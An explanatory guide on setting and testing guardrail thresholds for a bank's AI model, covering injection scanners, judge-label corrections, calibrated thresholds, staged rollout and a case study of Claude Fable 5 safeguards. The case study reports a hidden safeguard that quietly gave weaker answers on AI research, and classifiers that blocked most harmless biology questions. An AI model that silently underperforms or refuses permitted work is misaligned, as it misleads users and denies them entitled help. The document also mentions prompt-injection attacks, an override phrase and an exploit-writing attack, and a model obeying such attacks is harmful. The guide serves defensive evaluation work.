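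That interval applies only to attacks like the planted ones. Planting attacks is a good way to check that the scanner still catches known attacks in the live system, with its real formatting and message lengths, but it can't measure the share of all real attacks the scanner catches. The bank should report the two results separately. It must also exclude the 300 planted messages from its traffic figures, because they are as numerous as the real attacks in a month and would distort the measured precision.

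Planted attacks can test the reviewers too. If the developers hide 20 attacks among the messages the guardrail passed and the reviewers find 16, the reviewers probably miss about a fifth of the real attacks. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, two people independently read the same 80 conversations. One found faults in 15 and the other in 9, and seven of their eight disagreements were real faults that one of them had overlooked.

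### Correcting a model's labels

A language model can label far more texts than people can, but its mistakes bias the count. Suppose the bank wants to know how many of the 20,000 replies its guard passed contain investment advice. The model marks 800 of them, or 4%. Compliance officers had tested the model on replies with known labels, where it caught 80 of the 100 that gave advice and wrongly marked 12 of the 400 that didn't.

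If t is the true share of replies with advice, d is the judge's detection rate and f is its false-positive rate, then the judge should mark a share m = d × t + f × (1 − t). Solving for t gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

t = (m − f) / (d − f)

For the bank, t = (0.04 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03) = 1.3%, or about 260 replies instead of 800, because most of the judge's marks were false alarms.

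The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimates of d and f. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides an interval that accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates. Here the interval runs from 0 to 3.2%, or from no replies to about 650. Almost all of that width comes from testing the judge on only 400 allowed replies. With 4,000 allowed replies and the same 3% error rate, the interval would be 0.5% to 2.1%. When violations are rare, the officers should therefore spend most of their time on allowed replies. The paper's formula for the best split suggests about nine allowed replies for each one with advice in this case.

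The correction matters most when the judge marks few items. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge with a detection rate of 87.1% and a false-positive rate of 3.2% to decide whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism. At those rates, correction lowers a raw figure of 5% to 2.1% but hardly changes one of 20%. Pinterest's rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the labeller's false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. The bank's judge is well above that threshold, with a false-positive rate equal to three quarters of the measured rate.

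The formula can also produce impossible results. If the judge had marked only 2% of replies, the corrected share would have been negative. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a false-positive rate based on three labels made three of four corrected figures negative. No correction can recover violations if the judge marks nothing. The coffee chain's check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, although a reviewer had confirmed 23 faults in them.

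The corrected estimate is also less precise when the judge barely distinguishes good answers from bad ones, because the formula divides by d − f. Halving that difference roughly doubles the width of the interval. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that the difference can depend heavily on which model's answers are being judged. For one judge on biology questions, it was 0.38 with one model's answers and 0.09 with another's. Using the same error rates for both models could even make the worse one look better. If the bank replaces the model behind its assistant, it should test the judge again before using the old rates to correct results.

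### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference achieves the same goal without requiring the bank to know d or f. The judge labels everything, people label a random sample, and the bank uses the difference between the two sets of labels on that sample to correct the judge's total.

Suppose the officers read a random 1,000 of the 20,000 replies. The judge marked 40 of these as advice, and the officers mark only 13. The judge's rate was too high by 27 in 1,000, or 2.7 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 4% − 2.7% = 1.3%. This estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor. Without such a correction, a huge number of model labels can give a precise but wrong estimate. In every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), the interval calculated by treating the model's predictions as true failed to contain the real value.

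But the officers' labels alone would also have given 13 in 1,000, or 1.3%, with a smaller margin of error. The judge's many false alarms add noise that the sample has to remove. A tuned version, called PPI++, avoids this by giving the judge's labels a weight, typically between 0 and 1, that is lower when the labels are less informative. The table compares the approximate margins, in percentage points, assuming that the judge caught 10 of the 13 replies with advice. The last column is for a set of draft answers about savings, 30% of which give advice. It assumes a better judge, which catches 95% of the drafts that give advice and wrongly marks 1% of those that don't.

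| Method, with 1,000 human labels | Passed replies, 1.3% with advice | Draft answers, 30% with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Officers' labels only | ±0.7 | ±2.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.1 | ±1.1 |
| Tuned version | ±0.6 | ±1.1 |

The judge's labels are worth thousands of extra human labels for the draft answers, but about 200 for the rare violations that the guard let through. Lee and colleagues found a similar limit for the Rogan–Gladen correction. On a benchmark of people's preferences between chatbots, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for corrected labels to beat the same number of human labels used directly, though a small model was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

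The choice between the two corrections depends on how the bank picked the texts that people labelled. If they are a random sample of the replies in question, prediction-powered inference is more precise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for large samples. If the officers labelled a special set with extra violations, prediction-powered inference gives a biased answer, because the judge's average error depends on the share of violations in the set. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works with such a set, provided the judge makes each kind of mistake as often on it as on live replies.

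## How is the threshold chosen, and what if none is good enough?

Once the bank has measured both error rates, it can compare thresholds. It can choose the one with the lowest total cost of mistakes, or set a maximum false-positive rate and accept the detection rate that results. It can also set a stricter threshold to be confident that the true false-positive rate doesn't exceed the maximum.

### Pricing both mistakes

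Suppose a wrongful refusal costs the bank £5, the price of handling a phone call, and a missed attack costs £495. If a message has probability p of being an attack, letting it through costs p × £495 on average, and refusing it costs (1 − p) × £5. Refusing is cheaper when p is above

c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN) = 5 / (5 + 495) = 1%,

where c_FP is the cost of a false positive and c_FN the cost of a miss. With a miss costing 99 times as much as a false alarm, the bank should refuse a message even if there is a 98% chance that it is harmless.

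*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the formula to computer-security alerts. It counts a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or 9.1%. For both models tested, this was close to the threshold that minimized measured errors when misses were weighted this way. However, those models' scores had been converted into calibrated probabilities, which few ready-made scanners provide.

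The bank can also apply the rule to uncalibrated scores. One in 5,000 of its messages is hostile, so refusing a message is worthwhile if its score is at least about 50 times as common among attacks as among harmless messages (4,999 / 99).

A simpler method is to count the mistakes at every possible threshold. *SecureBank* (2025), a proposed security design for banks, did this, counting each miss as 50 false alarms. The best threshold on the validation data produced 34 false alarms and 13 misses, for a weighted total of 34 + 13 × 50 = 684. The developers then kept that threshold unchanged for the final test. The weight of 50 was an assumption, not an estimate of what fraud costs banks.

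Counting errors in a sample gives the wrong answer if attacks are far more common there than in live traffic. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026), which describes a detector of malicious speech, recommends lowering its threshold from 0.20 to 0.15 or less for financial transactions. In its test, a threshold of 0.10 reduced misses from 2.00% to 1.55% and raised false positives from 0.15% to 0.45%. At the bank's base rate, that change would catch about one more attack per million messages and flag 3,000 more harmless ones, which isn't worth it even if one miss counts as much as 99 false positives. If a tenth of the messages were attacks, it would catch 450 more attacks per million and flag 2,700 more harmless messages, which would easily be worth it at the same ratio.

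VoiceSHIELD's developers chose the default threshold of 0.20 because it gave the highest F1 score. Maximising F1 also implicitly sets how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, although nobody chose that ratio. If a detector's scores are true probabilities, the best threshold for F1 is half the highest F1 the detector can reach. For a detector whose highest F1 is 0.98, that threshold is 0.49, which treats a miss as about as bad as a false alarm.

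The cost rule works best when the bank can roughly estimate what each kind of mistake costs, which is hard for something like a data breach. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), which deals with poisoned documents in the collections that assistants search, leaves the cost ratio to the organisation's management and tries values from 1 to 20. If the bank tries a plausible range of ratios and the best threshold barely changes, it doesn't need a more exact estimate.

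### Fixing a false-positive budget

A team that can't estimate the harm from a missed attack may still know how many wrongful refusals it can tolerate. It can then set the threshold from harmless messages alone, using the quantile rule described earlier, and measure what share of its known attacks the guardrail catches. This suits the bank's injection scanner, because the bank has plenty of harmless messages and few real attacks.

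The resulting detection rate may be too low. When Bista and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a phishing detector and limited it to a 1% false-positive rate, its detection rate fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, and they concluded that they would reject it for that use. A team should therefore set a minimum detection rate before it sees the results, as the bank did when it wrote down its tolerable miss rates.

The true false-positive rate may also exceed the budget by chance. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 samples, each with about 500 harmless items. For each, they chose the lowest threshold that flagged no more than 5% of the harmless items. Only about half of these thresholds had a true false-positive rate of 5% or less. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over several parts of the sample,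 did no better.

### Holding the budget with 95% confidence

Tong and colleagues solve this problem by choosing a slightly higher threshold. The developers sort n harmless scores from lowest to highest and put the threshold at the kth. The true false-positive rate exceeds the budget a only if that score is too low, meaning that more than a fraction a of all harmless messages would score above it. For that to happen, at least k of the n scores must fall in the lowest 1 − a of all harmless scores. Each score has a probability of 1 − a of doing so, which gives

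P(over budget) = the sum, from j = k to n, of C(n, j) × (1 − a)^j × a^(n − j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The developers use the smallest k for which this probability is at most 5%. The calculation makes no assumption about the shape of the scores.

The most cautious choice is the highest score among the n harmless examples in the sample. The probability that this threshold is too low is (1 − a)^n, where a is the limit on the share of harmless messages refused. Keeping that probability to 5%, as in the rule of three, takes at least 59 harmless examples for a 5% limit, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for the bank's 0.1% limit.

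A larger sample allows a lower threshold, which catches more attacks. The table is for a 1% budget. Its last column assumes that the scores of attacks and harmless messages follow bell curves of equal width, with attacks averaging three standard deviations higher.

| Harmless examples | Examples that may score above the threshold | Average true false-positive rate | Attacks caught at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
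| 299 | 0 | 0.33% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.50% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.84% | 73% |
| Unlimited | 1% of them | 1.00% | 75% |

With the minimum sample, the bank would leave two thirds of its budget unused on average. The method is still worth using when exceeding the limit would have serious consequences, for example if the bank had promised a regulator that it would stay within the limit.

The same method can limit misses instead. Tong and colleagues applied it to forecasts of state-led mass killings, where a missed warning is worse than a false alarm. Only 60 of the 6,365 records were such cases. To keep false alarms to 40%, they had to accept a miss limit of about 20%, held with 90% confidence.

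### Conformal risk control

Conformal methods give a weaker guarantee, which holds on average rather than with a stated confidence. Bista and colleagues' version compares each new text's score with the scores of n harmless calibration texts. It counts the calibration scores that are at least as high, adds one, divides by n + 1, and flags the text if the result is no larger than the budget. If the bank repeated the procedure with many different calibration sets, the average false-positive rate would be within the budget, but the rate for any one set could be above it.

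With 1,000 harmless messages and a 1% budget, the three ways of setting the threshold compare as follows.

| Method | Calibration messages above the threshold | Average true false-positive rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the rate in the sample | 10 | 1.1% | 58% |
| Conformal | 9 | 1.0% | 46% |
| Tong and colleagues' method, 95% confidence | 4 | 0.5% | 3% |

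Conformal risk control extends the idea to mistakes that come in degrees. If a reply contains two of another customer's account numbers and the personal-data scanner masks only one, the bank could count that as half a miss. For each threshold, the developers add up the misses across n replies that contain such data, add one to count the next reply as a complete miss, and divide by n + 1. They then choose the highest threshold at which the result is within the limit. With 499 replies and a 1% limit, the misses may add up to no more than 4, because (4 + 1) / 500 is 1%.

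*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) formally requires that each loss lie between 0 and 1 and that it never increase as the threshold moves in one direction. The share of account numbers left visible meets the second condition because lowering the threshold never unmasks a number. The combined loss from misses and false alarms doesn't, because lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that without this second condition, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible value, whatever limit the team chose.

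*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares an average guarantee with a high-confidence one for monitors that check a model's output as it appears. Both kept false alarms within the limit, but monitors with the average guarantee caught more bad outputs. The paper suggests using the stricter, high-confidence guarantee when a single failure would be serious and calibration data is plentiful.

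They also counted a whole conversation as one false alarm if any part of it triggered the monitor. The bank could do the same by calibrating on the highest score in each harmless conversation. A 1% budget would then apply to conversations, however many messages each contained, and the bank would need at least 299 harmless conversations.

All of these guarantees assume that future traffic resembles the calibration sample. Formally, the calibration texts and the new text must be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change their joint probability. In one of Bista and colleagues' tests, a classifier calibrated for 1% false positives on legitimate emails from one collection flagged 2.1% of those from another. The 95% in Tong and colleagues' method accounts only for bad luck in drawing the sample, not for a new product, a payday or an outage that changes what customers write.

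### Separate thresholds for separate routes

The bank's threat model allows 0.1% false positives on typed messages and 0.5% on retrieved text, so the injection scanner needs a separate threshold and calibration set for each. The sets must contain at least 2,995 harmless typed messages and at least 598 harmless retrieved texts. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets a threshold and risk budget for each kind of field in a tool call, which for a payment might be the recipient and the amount. If the method can't certify a kind of field on its own, it pools that kind with others in a high-risk group.

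If the thresholds for five rails are each calibrated at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one exceeds its budget could be as high as 25%. Using 99% confidence for each would reduce that maximum to 5%, but would raise the minimum sample for a 0.1% budget to 4,603.

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* adjusts for trust in a document's source by multiplying the odds that the document is malicious by a factor between 0.25 and 20. With the bank's prices, a factor of 20 would lower the threshold on the scanner's own probability from 1% to about 0.05%, and a factor of 0.25 would raise it to about 4%. The adjustment relies on a source that the system has authenticated, because attackers would copy any text that raised the threshold, such as a heading that says "official bank letter".

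### Two thresholds with people in between

The bank can also refuse messages above an upper threshold, pass those below a lower one, and send the rest to staff. Suppose a review costs £1, the reviewer is always right, and p is the probability that a message is an attack. Review is then cheaper than passing the message when p × £495 is more than £1, and cheaper than refusing it when (1 − p) × £5 is more than £1. Staff should therefore review messages with p between 0.2% and 80%.

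That range is wide because review takes few resources in this example. In practice, the number of reviewers often determines the lower threshold. If staff can review 200 messages a day, or 0.4% of the bank's traffic, the developers can use a 0.1% budget for the upper threshold and a 0.5% budget for the lower one. About 50 harmless messages a day would then lead to refusals and another 200 would go to staff. Review suits uploaded letters better than live chat, where the customer has to wait for the reviewer.

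The plan fails if the share of uncertain cases grows after launch. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *UNIGUARD* with a small guard model they had trained on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in several forms, such as a prompt, a conversation or a record of an agent's actions. The guard decided a case if its confidence in its verdict exceeded a threshold, and deferred it otherwise. (A confidence threshold of 0.9, for example, is the same as two thresholds on the "unsafe" score, at 0.1 and 0.9.) The researchers tuned the threshold so that the guard would decide at least 80% of cases, then ran the guard on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies.

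| Benchmark | Decided automatically, no calibration training | F1 on those cases | Decided automatically, with calibration training | F1 on those cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench (agent records) | 34% | 87.5 | 73% | 75.0 |
| PolicyGuardBench (agents under written policies) | 42% | 79.9 | 78% | 67.2 |
| DynaBench (written policies) | 41% | 85.4 | 76% | 82.3 |

Without calibration training, a team that planned to review a fifth of cases would have had to review about three fifths. With it, the review share stayed between 22% and 27%. The training penalised the guard when its confidence in one form of a case didn't match how reliably it judged the other forms, and penalised overconfidence more. F1 on the automatic decisions was lower with the training, at least partly because the guard was deciding more of the hard cases. Whether the trained guard is the better choice depends on how much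 review costs and how accurate the reviewers are, and Pham and colleagues measured neither.

### A detector that no threshold could fix

*PIDS-Bench* shows how a detector can do very well on an ordinary test and still have no acceptable threshold. Its developers, Shire and Kim, trained three prompt-injection detectors on about 27,000 prompts. The detectors were a simple model based on word frequencies and two small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. They trained each language model five times with different random seeds.

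Shire and Kim tested the detectors on 1,472 hard-benign prompts. Of these, 872 came from public collections of conversations and instructions, filtered for topics such as security and system prompts. They wrote the other 600 to be difficult. All results except those in the last column are for a threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | F1, ordinary test | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Outside hard-benign prompts flagged | Specially written ones flagged | Lowest outside rate with F1 of at least 0.95 |
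|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.966 | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% | 24.1% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% | 27.7% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% | 22.6% |

DeBERTa had an F1 above 0.98 but flagged almost a third of the outside hard-benign prompts. Shire and Kim then tried thresholds from 0 to 1, looking for one that gave an F1 of at least 0.95 and flagged no more than 10% of those prompts. They found none for any detector or training run. The best single run flagged 12.3%.

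In one DeBERTa run, moving the threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 changed very little because 63% of the hard-benign prompts scored 0.1 or less and 32% scored 0.9 or more. Recalibrating the scores as probabilities roughly halved the detector's calibration error but didn't change its false-positive rate. This kind of recalibration keeps the prompts ranked in the same order, so it can't separate harmless prompts from attacks with similar scores.

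For the same reason, the threshold with the best F1 on validation data was 0.01 in one DeBERTa run and 0.904 in another, although the runs differed only in their random seed and performed almost equally well. Retraining a scanner could therefore change what it flags at a customer's fixed threshold, even if the vendor's headline results stay the same.

Shire and Kim also retrained the two language models with 419 extra hard-benign examples, written in a similar way to the 600 difficult ones. DeBERTa's false-positive rate on the specially written test prompts fell from 48.1% to 0.1%, but its rate on outside prompts barely changed, from 31.4% to 31.0%. DistilBERT's rate fell from 48.4% to 1.2% on the test prompts and from 46.1% to 39.0% on the outside prompts, though the second drop could have been chance. Changing the number of extra examples had no consistent effect on the outside rate. If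 the bank's developers wrote both the extra training examples and the test, they might believe they had solved a problem that customers would still have.

Much of the trouble came from prompts that sounded like instructions. DeBERTa flagged 59% of the outside prompts that used phrases such as "act as a" or "imagine you are", compared with 25% of the others. The word-frequency model gave a score of 0.717 to a request to explain why "disregard your system prompt" is a risky phrase.

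If one in 500 harmless messages at the bank is hard-benign, as in the earlier example, DeBERTa's 31.4% false-positive rate on those messages would add about 0.06 percentage points to its overall false-positive rate. That is more than half of the bank's budget for refused messages, and DeBERTa's 1.2% rate on ordinary prompts is already twelve times the budget.

### Scores with nothing in the middle

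A guard that reasons before it answers can be even harder to tune. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, examined a guard that writes about 238 tokens of reasoning before its verdict. Almost all of its scores (99.8%) were at zero or one. When Na allowed only 1% false positives, the guard kept about a tenth of its detection rate, probably because too many harmless texts share the top score, as with GPT-4.1 nano in OpenAI's test.

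Na's own guard, ResponseGuard, gives a score in a single step without writing any reasoning. It took 68 milliseconds per verdict, while the reasoning guard took about ten seconds, and its F1 on replies was slightly higher (77.3 against 76.6). Its scores were spread out and close to true probabilities. When it referred the least confident half of cases onward, its error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5% on the cases it kept.

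A smooth score makes it possible to tune the threshold but doesn't guarantee that any setting will be good enough. Na used ResponseGuard to check replies sentence by sentence. At a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 95% of harmful replies, but also 28.5% of harmless ones.

Running a guard several times and averaging its scores can produce more scores in the middle of the scale. Bista and colleagues averaged three runs of GPT-4o at a setting that lets its answers vary. This increased the number of different scores from 33 to 105 and raised detection from 28.5% to 73.2%, with a false-positive rate of about 0.5% in both cases. Averaging might help the reasoning guard less, because repeating its reasoning changed only 2.5% of its verdicts on text.

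### What to do when no threshold works

The easiest remedy is usually to soften the action. If the model answered flagged typed messages without account access, the customer with the confusing letter would still learn how to activate her card, while an attacker couldn't get the model to look anything up. A false alarm would then do much less harm, so the bank could accept more of them. In the bell-curve example, raising the allowed false-positive rate from 0.1% to 2% increases detection from 46% to 83%, which meets the bank's 20% limit on misses. About 1,000 customers a day would get the limited answer. The softer action still has to stop the attack, so just logging the flag wouldn't be enough.

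If most mistakes involve one kind of text, the bank can exclude that text from the scan. In PIDS-Bench, DistilBERT flagged 1.0% of harmless financial texts and 0.2% of medical ones, but an average of 25% of legal ones, with large differences between training runs. It caught at least 99% of attacks in those three fields but only 44% in computer code. A bank with such a detector could scan questions about payments but not uploaded contracts. A milder fix is to remove field names from tool outputs before the scan, which helped PIGuard. But an attacker can hide instructions in whatever the scanner skips, so the assistant shouldn't be able to look up balances or freeze cards while it reads a contract.

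Replacing the scanner makes more sense when it gives harmless texts and attacks the same scores throughout. Shire and Kim tested four ready-made models at their default settings on the same prompts.

| Model | Attacks caught, ordinary test | Outside hard-benign prompts flagged | Specially written ones flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI's classifier | 86% | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94% | 82.5% | 77.3% |
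| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 37% | 10.2% | 22.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 42% | 23.7% | 9.7% |

Protect AI's classifier flagged a tenth as many outside prompts as DeBERTa-PI while catching almost as many attacks. But its F1 was only 0.90, and it raised many false alarms on the specially written prompts. For a bank-specific rule, such as the one on investment advice, a guard that takes a written policy as input may be a better replacement than another fixed-category scanner. Either way, the bank has to repeat its tests with the new product.

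Retraining on the bank's own data takes the most work, but it may be the only remedy if every available scanner mistakes customers' ordinary language for attacks. Shire and Kim did not try training on prompts like the outside ones, so their results don't rule out this approach. The added training examples should be real messages that the scanner wrongly flagged, and the test messages should come from different customers in later weeks. The bank would also need enough attacks in the training data to keep the scanner from learning to pass everything. After retraining, the developers should freeze the scanner and use harmless messages that they haven't used before to set a new threshold, as Bista and colleagues advise.

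If none of these remedies brings both error rates within the bank's limits, the bank can remove the feature that creates the risk. For example, it could stop passing payment references to the model, so customers would see them only in the ordinary list of payments.

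## How is a rail tried on live traffic, and when must it be tested again?

A rail that meets both of the bank's limits in testing can still behave unexpectedly on live traffic. The bank can limit the damage by releasing the rail in stages. The rail first only records which messages it would have blocked, then blocks messages for a small share of customers, and finally blocks them for everyone. Later changes to the model, the scanner or the customers can make the test results out of date.

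### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a rail scores live traffic and records its decisions without acting on them. If the bank has an older rail, the old rail should keep blocking during the trial, and the new rail should also score the messages that the old rail refuses.

Cisco's *Tuning*, a guide to the company's DefenseClaw guardrail, describes a staged rollout. A team starts in "observe" mode, which raises alerts but blocks nothing. It then adjusts which detectors run, edits the pattern rules and sets the severity thresholds before switching to "action" mode. By default, the final policy blocks findings of High severity or above and raises an alert for Medium ones.

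Cisco's guide suggests narrow fixes for false alarms that, unlike a higher threshold, don't affect detection on other text. A team can suppress one known false positive, remove metadata before the judging model reads it, or raise the number of personal details that a tool result must contain before it triggers an alert. The guide also corrects earlier documentation, which implied that developers could change settings, such as "action_threshold", that aren't available in the code. Shadow mode is a good time to check that moving a threshold changes the number of flags.

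Cloudflare gives likely attacks low scores, and it suggests logging prompts that score below 40 and reading them. If the log contains legitimate prompts, the team lowers the threshold, for example to 25. If attacks are getting through, it raises the threshold to 50. Once the team is confident, it changes the action from "Log" to "Block".

This procedure can miss attacks because the log contains only prompts that triggered the rule. An attack that scores 60 never appears in it, and Cloudflare doesn't explain how a team would find one. If the bank planned to block below 20, logging everything below 50 would at least show it the attacks that scored between 20 and 49. To look for attacks that scored higher, reviewers also have to read a random sample of the messages that the rail passed, drawn by score band as described earlier.

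Two weeks of shadow mode would cover 700,000 of the bank's messages. At the 0.1% limit, about 700 would be false alarms, few enough for staff to read them all and sort them by language and topic. The logs also show what a test on stored texts can't, for example how long the scanner takes at busy times, how often it fails to respond, and how many conversations set off several rails.

### Blocking for a small share of customers

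In shadow mode, a customer whose message the rail flags still gets the normal answer, so the bank can't see what she would have done after a refusal. She might have reworded the question, phoned the bank or given up.

In shadow mode, an attacker's first attempt reaches the model, so they may have no reason to try again, but once the rail blocks them, they can keep changing the wording. If each new version had an independent 10% chance of passing, ten attempts would give about a 65% chance that at least one would pass. Honest customers may also learn to avoid certain words or stop asking certain questions, which lowers the measured false-positive rate without improving the rail.

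The next stage is therefore to turn on blocking for a random 5% of customers and only log flags for the rest. The developers should assign customers, not messages, to the two groups. Otherwise the same customer could get a refusal and then an answer to the same question.

If the rail wrongly flags 0.1% of messages, the blocking group will receive about 35 wrongful refusals in two weeks, and the rail will wrongly flag about 665 messages in the other group without blocking them. Suppose 21 of the 35 refused customers (60%) phone the bank within a day, compared with 133 of the 665 (20%) in the other group. The refusals then caused extra calls in about 40% of cases, so at full use the bank could expect 20 more calls a day. This estimate is rough because, with only 35 refusals, the true rate of calls after a refusal could be anywhere from 44% to 74%.

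Before this stage begins, the bank needs a written rule for when to stop it. At the 0.1% limit, the blocking group would get an average of 2.5 wrongful refusals a day. The bank could decide to stop if reviewers confirm eight or more in one day, which would happen by chance only about once in eight months if the true rate were at the limit. The count would reach eight on 93% of days if the true rate were five times the limit, but on only 13% of days if it were double. A second rule, to stop after 28 in a week, would catch a doubling about nine times in ten. Reviewers should count customers instead of messages, since one person who keeps rewording a question could otherwise bring the day's count to eight alone.

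Rolling back should require changing only one setting, such as Cisco's switch from "action" to "observe", and someone on duty needs permission to change it. If no other rail is in place, the bank may prefer to cut off the assistant's access to accounts until the developers find the fault.

If neither rule triggers, the bank can extend blocking to a quarter of customers and then to everyone. Every refusal should come with a way to appeal, such as a button that sends the message to staff. A person must review each appeal, because attackers can use the button too.

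### What complaints leave out

A team that skips most of this testing and waits for complaints could miss a large rise in wrongful refusals. If the rail wrongly refuses 50 customers a day and one in 25 complains, the bank receives two complaints a day. If wrongful refusals doubled, it would receive about four, which the team could easily mistake for normal daily variation.

The people who complain are also unrepresentative. A customer who writes Hindi in Latin letters may assume that the assistant can't read it and never learn that a scanner blocked the message. Others go elsewhere. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Anthropic's Claude, partly because its safeguards kept intervening. Users can't complain about a change they can't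 see, such as a line that the rail removed from a letter before the model read it.

Complaints reveal almost no misses, so most reports of misses will come from people who are looking for them. A fraudster whose attack worked has no reason to report it, and a customer who asked which fund to buy may be pleased to get an answer. If the assistant reveals someone's balance to a stranger, the account holder isn't in the conversation to see it.

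### The Claude Fable 5 safeguards

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with strict rails for all users at once, and it loosened them later. The rails were classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). If a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user got a notice. Anthropic said that it had tuned the classifiers conservatively and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. It also began storing all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find false positives.

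According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, this rerouting was automatic only in some products. Developers who used the model through the API got a refusal with a reason, unless they had set up a fallback. If the bank's assistant ran on such a model, its developers would have to decide what customers see when the vendor's rail fires.

Under a fourth safeguard, Fable 5 gave a weaker answer, without telling the user, when it detected work on building leading AI models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was sabotaging others while using its best model for the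 same research.

The outcry was a poor measure of how many people the safeguard had affected, because those people had no way of knowing that it had weakened their answers. The outcry began with a paragraph in a 319-page document.

Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, so that flagged requests went to Opus 4.8 with a notice. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, while a hidden one can have a narrower target and "very few false positives". Anthropic also told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. It did not quantify the increase in either statement.

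Later that month, Anthropic had to retest because of a new attack. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case to write code that exploited one. The US government responded on June 12 with export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could do the same things, but that the company trained a new classifier anyway. It blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

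According to the same announcement, Anthropic set its classifiers to block requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. It made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin was widest in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. Constantin's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (2026) reports that the blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define harmless biology, retrained the classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model.

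| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect on harmless requests | Reported effect on misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions, some of them on harmless requests | No progress on cyberattack tests; no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of a bug bounty |
| June 11 | Hidden safeguard made visible | More false positives possible; no figure | No figure in the statements |
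| June 30 | New cybersecurity classifier | More harmless coding requests flagged; no figure | Over 99% of one technique blocked |
| August 7 | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | No miss rate in the announcement |
| September 1 | Narrower cybersecurity rules, with Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code | Separate coverage tests in the system card |

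For the August change, Anthropic said only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. It didn't say how many harmful requests got past the old classifier or how many get past the new one. A company may have good reasons not to publish such figures for biological weapons, but without them outsiders can't tell whether the 85% came with more missed harmful requests.

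### Fallback rates and false-positive rates

A fallback rate is the share of all requests or sessions that a safeguard reroutes, whether harmful or not. A false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it reroutes. Suppose a biology classifier reroutes 1,000 requests a day, 950 of them harmless and 50 harmful, and an update cuts the total by 85%, to 150. The new fallback rate is the same whichever 150 requests are still rerouted. If they include all 50 harmful ones, the update has removed only false positives. If they include only 10 harmful ones, the update has also let through 40 harmful requests that the old classifier caught.

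A low overall rate can also hide a very high rate in one subject. For *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous tester gave 120 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam benchmark to Fable 5.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
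| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Opus 4.8 answered every question. The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes. The sample was only the first 15 questions in each subject, but 15 blocks out of 15 still implies a true block rate of at least about 80% for similar questions. This is consistent with Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions, because most sessions don't involve biology.

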